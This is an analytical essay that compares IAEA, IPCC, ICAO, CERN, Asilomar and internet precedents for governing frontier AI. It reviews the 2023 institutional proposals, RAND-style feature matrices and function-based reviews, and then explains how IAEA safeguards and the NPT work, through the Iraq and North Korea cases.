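# Comparing Nuclear, Climate, Aviation, CERN, Biotechnology and Internet Precedents for Governing AI

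## Why AI policy borrows from earlier technologies

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to start from an institution that already exists. They point to an earlier technology or problem, describe how governments or scientists dealt with it, and suggest something similar for AI. The earlier case then serves as a precedent. Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and six precedents come up again and again:

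- For nuclear technology, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.
- For climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to assess the research for governments, without prescribing policy.
- In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards, and national regulators must certify an aircraft design before it enters ordinary service.
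- CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory that governments set up in 1954, after Niels Bohr and other scientists had lobbied for it, as Chatham House recounts.
- In biotechnology, leading biologists in 1974 asked their colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments, and a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety guidelines a year later.
- On the internet, anyone could launch a website or a program without a regulator's permission, and the law dealt with harm afterwards, if at all.

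### Precedent and metaphor

A precedent suggests how AI could be governed, which a figure of speech may not do. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" is proposing an agency, a treaty and rules, at least in outline, while someone who calls AI "the new electricity" is only predicting that it will spread through the whole economy.

A proposal to model an AI institution on an earlier one usually also implies a picture of AI itself. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas calls these pictures "reflected analogies" in his 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. The name "IAEA" makes people think of bombs and uranium, for example, while "CERN" makes them think of physicists sharing a machine. According to Maas, such pictures affect which of AI's problems people see as global and whether a new organisation seems feasible.

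A person who invokes a precedent may be claiming that AI resembles an earlier case, that the institution used in that case would work for AI, or often both. Either claim can be true without the other. AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use (useful for peaceful and for military or harmful purposes), and many researchers think both could cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't follow that inspectors could do for AI what they do for uranium, because they account for a physical material and a trained AI model is a computer file. Conversely, nobody thinks AI resembles carbon dioxide, yet a panel of scientists could read the research on AI and report to governments.

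An institution can therefore suit AI even if AI differs in many ways from what the institution was built to govern. Each institution relies on particular features of what it governs, and a difference counts against using it for AI only if AI lacks one of those features.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that the comparison can be useful even though the two domains differ, a difference critics often cite to dismiss such work. Copying an institution does require close similarity, she argues, but scholars also take concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings from the nuclear case. For example, the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it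 as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI plan that locks in one country's lead could meet the same response. The plan also makes it easier to discuss bold proposals now, because statesmen once seriously discussed one.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is limited by its concession to the critics about institutions, the point that matters to anyone who wants an agency built. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so the sample leans towards people who found the comparison worthwhile. Hatz reports that some of the reviewed scholars are themselves cautious, noting that the nuclear age happened only once and that history does not show what would have followed from a different choice.

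### The proposals of 2023

France and Canada were considering an intergovernmental panel on AI, similar to the IPCC, as early as 2018. But proposals based on such precedents multiplied in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months.

In April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI and, with the computer scientist Anka Reuel, for a neutral, non-profit "International Agency for AI", as he later recalled in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. The nuclear comparison gained its most influential backers on 22 May, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence (systems far more capable than people). The agency would oversee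 any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute (the specialised chips and computing time that AI needs). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make the idea workable.

Readers remember the essay for its comparison to the IAEA, but it also uses the internet as a precedent. The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, and they judged the risks of that spring's systems to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Their plan applied the IAEA model only above the threshold, so it depended almost entirely on where the threshold was set and who would notice when a model crossed it.

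Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). He was guarded, saying he "would be favorable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Global News. In July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models, although the three do very different jobs. He also gave three reasons why governing AI would be hard: powerful models were already in public hands, AI tools can move around the world with very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The second reason matters for the IAEA model because the agency's inspectors need something to trace.

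Others took up the remaining precedents. In August, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, borrowing from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. States could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing a secure international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

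Two weeks later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) made a proposal at the opposite end of the scale. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* called for a body inspired by the IPCC that would at first only establish facts about AI's capabilities and risks, and would avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority. Two of the signatories, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted bodies like both the IPCC and CERN, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

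These proposals differed fundamentally. A company that welcomes a fact-finding panel may have good reason to oppose a consortium that would stop it from building frontier models. Advocates could agree that AI was dangerous, and even that it resembled nuclear technology, and still disagree about whether private firms should keep building it.

By that autumn Maas and his colleague José Jaime Villalobos had counted 49 proposals for new international AI institutions, in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. They note that modelling a new body on an old one is only one option. Governments can also regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing organisations, or invent an institution with no model. They warn that people who draw on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed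 since those were founded. They say that states now tend to extend old norms or bodies rather than found new ones, and that the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This objection to the whole method would apply even if AI matched the precedent in every technical respect.

In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) made an early attempt to choose institutions without first deciding which earlier technology AI most resembles. Ho called the comparisons then in circulation (ICAO, CERN, the IAEA) a useful start, but argued that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. Ho asked first which benefits and risks need international management, then what functions (the jobs an institution does, such as assessing evidence or setting standards) those require, and only then which organisation could perform them.

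### How a comparison changes policy

Institutional precedents are a small part of the comparisons made with AI. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five categories by what each one describes. The examples below are his, listed with the issues that each tends to draw attention to.

| Category | What the analogy describes | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
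| Essence | What AI is | A black box | Opacity and weak accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | An agent | Goals, incentives, harm from many systems interacting |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | A legal entity | Whether to grant some form of legal personhood |
| Function | How people use AI | A critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | AI's side effects | A pollutant of society | The quality of online information |

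Maas argues that such comparisons can affect policy at five stages, starting well before legislators are involved. The first is invention and investment. Some historians credit the phrase "computer on wheels" with keeping engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. The second is research, where the terms in use influence which disciplines take up a problem. The third is the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained from vivid talk of the injuries, while similar talk about "killer robots" has had less effect. The fourth is drafting policy, where a comparison steers officials toward some tools and away from others. If they regard AI as a "product", they turn to product-safety law, which does not cover risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

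The fifth stage is legislation and the courts, where the choice of analogy can decide who is liable. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for content that other people create. It does not protect an "information content provider", meaning someone who creates or helps to create the unlawful content. Suppose a chatbot invents a false and damaging claim about a real person. The company is probably immune if a judge regards the chatbot as a kind of search engine that passes on what others have written, but it can be liable if the judge regards the chatbot as the author of the claim. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* notes that the second reading could threaten the viability of many AI products. The US Supreme Court heard two cases in 2023 that could have clarified how far Section 230 reaches,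 *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, but decided both without doing so.

Outside a courtroom, a comparison can shift opinion at the margin. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned towards police and prisons, while those who read "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order, though it was smaller in the "virus" group. More recent work has measured AI metaphors directly. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in January 2026, which gathered over 12,000 metaphors from Americans across a year. The warmth and competence in people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI and their use of it, even after accounting for demographics. These findings concern the public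 and do not establish that invoking the IAEA has influenced any government.

A bad comparison can also remain in force after it stops being useful if lawmakers write it into a legal definition. Maas cites the fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers" in 1990s US export rules as a case in which the law treated a fast-moving technology as far more static than it was. The threshold of capability or compute proposed by OpenAI's founders would have the same problem.

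### From chips to copies

Whether an institution would work for AI depends a good deal on when it intervenes, so it helps to know the order of the stages in developing a frontier model.

To train an AI model, developers need very large numbers of specialised chips, which they own or rent in data centres. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. The trained weights are the finished product in the sense that anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

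A period of internal use usually follows, in which the company's staff test the model and may use it for work such as writing software. The company then releases the model in one of two ways. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor use, alter the model or switch it off. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The last stage is copying. Downloaders can duplicate open weights without limit, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Copying can also happen before release, since a thief or a disloyal employee could take the weights during the period of internal use.

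The precedents apply to different stages of building and releasing an AI system. Nuclear-style inspectors would monitor chips and training. A laboratory like CERN would do some of the training itself. An aviation-style regulator would have to approve a system before it moved from internal use to release, while the rules of the open internet would mostly apply after release. A climate-style panel would report on every stage without controlling any of them.

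Control of AI is easiest to imagine before a model is trained. Hatz summarises the argument of Sastry and colleagues that chips are the nearest thing in AI to fissile material because, unlike data or algorithms, they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. The same researchers concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium, because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are released. A government that controlled every chip used in training could still do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

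The rapid progress of AI affects both the institutions that might govern AI and the study of precedents for them. Ho doubted in 2023 that an international standard-setter could keep up with the risks, given the pace of progress and the shortage of expertise in governments. Hatz noticed that earlier research mostly covered the 1940s, when physicists were worrying about a bomb that did not yet exist, while later research turned to the inspections and treaties of the decades after it was built. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can finish studying it.

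## Tables and reviews that test several precedents at once

Researchers comparing several precedents on equal terms have mostly used one of two methods. Some list characteristics, such as whether a technology is dual-use, and record in a feature matrix which ones AI and the earlier technologies have. Others list functions and look for institutions that already perform them, so they don't have to decide first what AI resembles. With both methods, the results depend heavily on who draws up the list.

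### A feature matrix from RAND

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Its central table has four rows, which show whether each technology poses security or safety risks, is dual-use, has high barriers to competing in its development, and involves physical assets that someone can control.

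Nuclear technology gets a "yes" in every row of the table, including risk, dual use, high barriers and controllable physical assets. Encryption products get a "yes" for risk and dual use, but a "no" for high barriers and physical assets. Genetic engineering gets a "yes" for risk and for physical assets, such as cell cultures, but a "no" for dual use and high barriers. The internet gets a "yes" for dual use and physical assets, a "no" for risk, and "decreasing over time" for barriers.

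Some of these entries apply only to a particular period. Vermeer explains in a footnote that the genetic engineering column describes policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, and that the technology and its threats have changed since. He also excludes biological weapons from that column. The internet's "no" for risk reflects its early years, as he notes that safety and security concerns arose much later.

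AI has no column of its own. Vermeer considers even generative AI too varied for a single verdict, so he draws three conditional conclusions:

- If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may suit it. Something like the IAEA might help, provided that all parties agree on which risks to limit and that other countries can enjoy the benefits without building their own AI research infrastructure.
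- If the risks are minimal, the internet is a useful model. Governments would fund promising research that lacks commercial backers and ideally leave governance to the private sector.
- If AI is dangerous but has few barriers to entry, the genetic engineering model may be more useful. Trusted bodies such as the US National Academies would help researchers and companies agree on norms.

Encryption fits the last case at least as well as genetic engineering does, but Vermeer uses it as a warning. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but determined users got it anyway. A precedent can therefore match AI closely and still be a bad model, because a government that follows it may fail in the same way.

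### Scoring AI on the same table

The scores below are the author's own arithmetic, not RAND's. They cover two aspects of AI separately. The first is training a frontier model, which is risky, dual-use and expensive, and needs chips that a government could control, so all four entries are "yes". The second is a frontier model's weights after its developer has published them. These are still risky and dual-use, but anyone can download them and no physical asset is left to control, so the entries are yes, yes, no and no. A precedent gets one point for each matching entry, and "decreasing over time" matches neither yes nor no.

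| Precedent | Training a frontier model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 4 | 2 |
| Internet | 2 | 1 |
| Encryption products | 2 | 4 |
| Genetic engineering, as published | 2 | 2 |
| Genetic engineering, if dual-use | 3 | 3 |

An AI model resembles nuclear technology before its developer publishes the weights and encryption after. People who disagree about whether AI is like nuclear weapons may have different stages in mind, and a table with a single column for AI would hide this.

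The last row follows up the footnote on genetic engineering. If genetic engineering's dual-use entry becomes "yes", it moves from a tie into sole second place in both columns. It shares controllable physical assets with training and low barriers with released weights. The change is easy to defend. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements, includes the treaty against biological weapons and dates the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme from 1973, two years before Asilomar.

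Every row counts equally here, but a government interested mainly in inspections might want to count physical assets double. For training, the internet and genetic engineering (as published) would then score three out of five and encryption two. Nuclear technology would still come first under any positive weighting, because it matches training in every row. Encryption would also stay first for released model weights, because it matches them in every row.

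Choosing different rows can change which precedent scores highest. Vermeer says he picked characteristics that one or more of the four precedents share. This excludes any characteristic that only AI has, so a table built this way will tend to make AI look familiar. The table also omits some characteristics that he discusses in the text, such as who leads development. He observes that private companies lead the development of AI and genetic engineering, whereas governments dominated nuclear technology and started the development of encryption products. If we add a row for private leadership and keep the "yes" for dual use, genetic engineering ties with nuclear technology for training and with encryption for released weights, with four points out of five in each case. The internet still scores lower, even if we count it as privately led. The new entry for genetic engineering is open to dispute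 for the 1970s, when many of the scientists who paused their experiments worked at universities, so one debatable judgement can change the result.

The row on physical assets has a similar problem. The internet and encryption both run on computer hardware, but the table marks the internet "yes" and encryption "no", on the grounds that encryption is mainly knowledge and software. Released weights also run on hardware. If we treat them like the internet, their last entry becomes "yes", and nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering (as published) tie at three points. With the amended dual-use entry, genetic engineering has the highest score, with four.

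Yes-or-no entries also hide differences of scale. Nuclear weapons and encryption products both get a "yes" for risk, though Vermeer thinks the national security risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller than the risks people fear from AI. He also points out that the characteristics in his nuclear scenario could describe automated vehicles. Few people would want an international inspectorate like the IAEA for those vehicles, so a match on these characteristics is weak evidence that AI needs one.

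### Sorting by function

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) start by naming eight functions that need to be performed. Four concern research and its spread: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute.

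They then ask which functions would serve which aims. Setting standards gets a "yes" for both harmonising regulation and ensuring safe development. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, the functions closest to nuclear inspectors' work, get only a "maybe" for safe development. They get a "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, such as the pressure on states to regulate weakly for fear of falling behind. On this analysis, the case for inspectors rests mainly on rivalry between states.

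Ho and colleagues group the eight functions into four possible institutions. Maas and Villalobos use seven models in the Institute for Law & AI review that counted 49 proposals. The table below pairs the institutions with the models, following Maas and Villalobos's own placements.

| Job | Ho and colleagues | Institute for Law & AI | Precedents named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | IPCC |
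| Agree on a response | No separate body | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G20, Asilomar guidelines, ICANN (which manages internet domain names) |
| Set and align rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force, IAEA |
| Check and enforce | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, arms control treaties |
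| Respond to emergencies | No separate body | Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board |
| Do research together | AI Safety Project | International joint research | CERN, the ITER fusion project |
| Share the benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's fuel bank |

Maas and Villalobos use the IAEA to illustrate four of their seven models. It appears as a regulator, an inspectorate and the keeper of a nuclear fuel bank, and they suggest its 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents as a neglected model for early warning. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" could mean any of these. Very different technologies can also give rise to institutions that do the same job. Maas and Villalobos put the Asilomar guidelines and ICANN in the same row, although genetic engineering and the internet have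 only one entry in common in the RAND table.

One review has four models and the other seven because the reviewers divide the functions more or less finely. Ho and colleagues acknowledge other ways to divide the functions among organisations. The grouping can still matter in practice, since a state might accept an organisation that recommends standards but refuse to join one that also polices them.

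A list of functions narrows the comparison between AI and earlier technologies to the features that each one requires. The comparison is still necessary, because inspectors need something to inspect, and Ho and colleagues propose monitoring only "where feasible".

Wasil and colleagues combine the two methods. They chose five security agreements because each deals with dual-use technology, then asked what each agreement is for, what powers it grants, who governs it and what happened when a state did not comply. The five are the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention.

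Their main lesson is that an agreement needs verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people went undetected under the treaty until defectors exposed it. The OPCW, by contrast, can send inspectors at short notice, and member states cannot refuse them.

The cases that Wasil and colleagues describe also show that inspectors can confirm a violation without having discovered it or being able to end it. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA inspected afterwards. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the chemical weapons treaty.

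The study's lesson about balancing transparency against privacy is less well supported. In their summary, Wasil and colleagues say the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons because it was concerned about proprietary information, but in the case study they say it thought the protocol was too weak to detect cheating. For an AI treaty, the first reason would favour less intrusive inspections and the second more intrusive ones.

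Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) came out of a workshop that the company held at its headquarters in October 2023. Outside experts wrote the five institutional case studies, on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and a group of financial bodies. Two senior executives conclude in the foreword that the question should be less about "which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about functions. They list three outcomes they want: managing globally significant risks, making national regulations work together, and giving more people access to AI's benefits. Four functions serve these outcomes:

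- monitoring and managing global risks
- setting common standards
- building scientific consensus
- widening access to resources

This is a sensible approach, and close to what Ho and colleagues had done a year earlier. But Microsoft sells AI, and its list has no separate entry for controlling inputs, a function that could limit what the company builds. The compatible national regulations it lists as an outcome would also make it cheaper to sell the same product in many countries. Five of the eleven people in Ho's group also worked for AI companies: three at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one as a contractor for OpenAI. Such ties are a good reason to check what is missing from a list of functions, though they don't invalidate it.

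### Which cases get in

The debate about AI largely determined which precedents these studies tested. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them, though he also wanted cases that differed from one another. Microsoft studied institutions that had come up in policy discussions during 2023. Maas and Villalobos collected examples that other authors commonly cite. The repeated appearance of the IAEA and ICAO in these reviews is therefore not very surprising, and it shouldn't count as several independent findings in their favour.

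The RAND table has no column for aviation, climate or CERN, so readers cannot use it to judge whether any of them would have been a better precedent than nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues looked only at agreements that states concluded, which excludes failures such as the Baruch Plan. All five of their cases are security agreements, so they cannot show what happens to a technology that governments leave open. The five do not include the internet or encryption, which Vermeer also describes as dual-use.

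The Institute for Law & AI review goes furthest beyond the usual precedents. It adds 24 examples that AI researchers rarely mention, such as the database of import and export reports kept under the treaty on trade in endangered species. But it covers only proposals for new institutions, and its authors say they did not always assess how effective a model is. They also list several kinds of institution, including regional human rights courts, that they left out because hardly anyone had proposed them for AI.

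The December 2023 interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI cited existing institutions as examples without analysing their effectiveness or their effect on human rights. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) criticise the body for this in *AI Global Governance*, a draft report for two non-profit organisations. The omission of human rights is serious, because an institution can do its job well and still treat people badly. The draft report assesses 17 mechanisms, including the UN committees that oversee human rights treaties and the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records.

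Their criterion brings out facts that fall outside the other studies' questions. CERN shares its research openly and is well insulated from individual governments, but civil society groups appear to have no way to take part in its decisions. Gavi gives civil society a permanent seat on its board, though the people who depend on its vaccines have no direct voice. Canales and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mostly on public sources and a few interviews. They also drew nearly all their cases from the UN report and the academic literature, so they do more to correct the criterion than the choice of cases.

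### Using a precedent without a close match

All this assumes that a precedent is useful only if it provides an institution to copy. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy found that researchers also take concepts, warnings and bolder options from it. She argues that these uses need only "some minimal commonality" between the two fields. If she is right, a precedent that scores low in a feature matrix could still be useful.

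Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, combining "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then checked the references in the works she had selected. She also included only works that made recommendations for AI, which further skews the sample towards people who found the comparison worthwhile. Because she searched only for work in English, readers can learn little from the review about how Chinese or Russian researchers use the comparison.

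The works fall into four problem areas. Some examine the early years of a transformative technology, including attempts by physicists to keep fission research secret. Others cover international security and strategy, or international institutions and agreements. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation, where nuclear law offers precedents for liability and accident reporting. Hatz calls this last group quite optimistic, which makes sense because a national regulator can order a company to admit inspectors without a rival power's consent.

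Concepts from other fields are easiest to apply to AI when researchers rebuild them for it. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, built a model that combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In this model, investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Readers can check each assumption against AI directly, so the model does not depend on AI resembling a bomb.

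A precedent's predictions are harder to carry over to AI than its vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could attack their critical AI infrastructure. The threat will deter states only if a rival can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it, so the prediction depends on whether AI resembles nuclear weapons in these respects.

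Warnings also depend on resemblance, but only in the feature that caused the failure. According to Hatz, Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Developers who delay might count on secrecy to keep rivals far enough behind, but Ord expects the key ideas to leak. His warning applies if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones did, even if the technologies differ in other ways. It would be much weaker if a company could keep its methods secret for years.

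Hatz adds that differences can also be informative, as when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but they can reach that conclusion only by identifying what made the policy succeed and showing that AI lacks it. They are still comparing features, so they can make the same mistakes about which ones matter.

Using a precedent to widen the range of options depends least on its resemblance to AI. Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an American government report, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, later worked out a scheme for it. A researcher who wants to discuss international control of compute can cite both without claiming that chips are like uranium. Neither shows that such a scheme would work, since nobody ever put one into practice. Resemblance matters more for getting a government to listen.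 Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the openness to radical proposals from 1944 to 1951 to the spectacular impact of the bomb and the sense of crisis that followed. Campaigners for an equally radical AI scheme could expect a similar hearing only if AI caused comparable alarm.

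## The case for treating AI like nuclear technology

People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually start from four similarities. They believe both could kill enormous numbers of people. Rival states want both, and each fears the other getting ahead. Few organisations can produce either. Both also have peaceful uses that the rest of the world wants, so a simple ban has little appeal. Supporters of the comparison therefore want the producers to continue under inspection, and other countries to share the benefits in return for not building the dangerous version themselves.

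Bill Gates combined the first and last points in 2019 when he likened AI to nuclear technology, calling both promising and dangerous. More recently, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as an example. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who think the comparison is a mistake, recount both episodes in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

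The most detailed version of the argument, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), relies on the small number of producers. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects that governments could govern frontier AI by focusing on five to ten companies. He notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers stopped needing ever more compute for better models, or learned to spread training across many small sites.

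### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA, founded in 1957, does not guard nuclear material. Its inspectors work more like auditors, and a case can pass through six steps:

1. The state declares its material. It signs a safeguards agreement, reports all the nuclear material it holds and gives the agency the design of each plant. From then on, operators record whatever enters or leaves.
2. Inspectors visit. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for a laboratory, and check the seals and cameras they left last time.
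3. They compare what they found with the books.
4. If the two don't match, the agency asks the state to explain, and it can request a special inspection of places outside the normal routine.
5. If the explanation fails, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and call on it to put things right.
6. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members uses a veto.

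The comparison in the third step is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. The books then show 110 kg. If inspectors find 107 kg, the 3 kg unaccounted for could be due to theft, but it could also be due to measurement error or material stuck in the pipes.

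The agency judges how serious a gap is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. Its standard goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
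| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The missing 3 kg in the example is well under one significant quantity. But if a big plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and operators can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can't rely on the subtraction alone there, so they also use cameras and seals and are on site almost all the time.

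AI has no agreed counterpart to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. Belfield and several governments have used 10^26 operations of training compute as a sign that a model deserves scrutiny, but this is only a proxy for danger. Belfield also expects regulators to raise the compute threshold as technology advances, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

### Why inspectors need the treaty

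When governments founded the IAEA, its inspectors could check only the materials and plants that the agency had helped to supply or that a state chose to put under inspection. A country could join and keep the rest of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, changed this through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the treaty's members agree to share as fully as possible. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass weapons on, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

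Suppliers also agree not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. This gives a government that wants reactors a reason to admit inspectors. Without the treaty, the IAEA would have a method of accounting for nuclear material but little power to make a reluctant state submit to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and inspectors see only some of their facilities.

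The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear industries to inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only where they choose. This arrangement would suit frontier AI badly, because the countries that most need inspecting are the ones in the lead. An exact copy of the NPT would make inspections mandatory in Kenya but voluntary in American and Chinese laboratories. A useful version would have to require the leading powers to accept inspections too, which the NPT never did.

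Peaceful use is also easier to distinguish from weapons use with nuclear technology than with AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. An inspector who finds 90% enriched uranium in a country that claims to want only electricity has good reason to investigate. The same AI model can help a student with chemistry and help someone else with a chemical weapon, and inspecting the model's weights wouldn't reveal who was going to use it.

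### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA's three hardest cases went wrong for different reasons, so they tell us different things about an agency for AI.

Iraq had signed the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They had been asked to account only for declared material, and they found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium at places it hadn't declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. The full extent of this work became known only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers than they had under an ordinary safeguards agreement.

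In 1997 the Board responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear activities can decline.

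North Korea was a better test of the inspectors. After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples suggested that there had been several operations, and that North Korea might be hiding more plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, and the Council passed a resolution that merely urged North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had discovered the violation itself and followed its procedure almost perfectly, but it still failed because the states that received its report were unwilling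 or unable to make North Korea comply.

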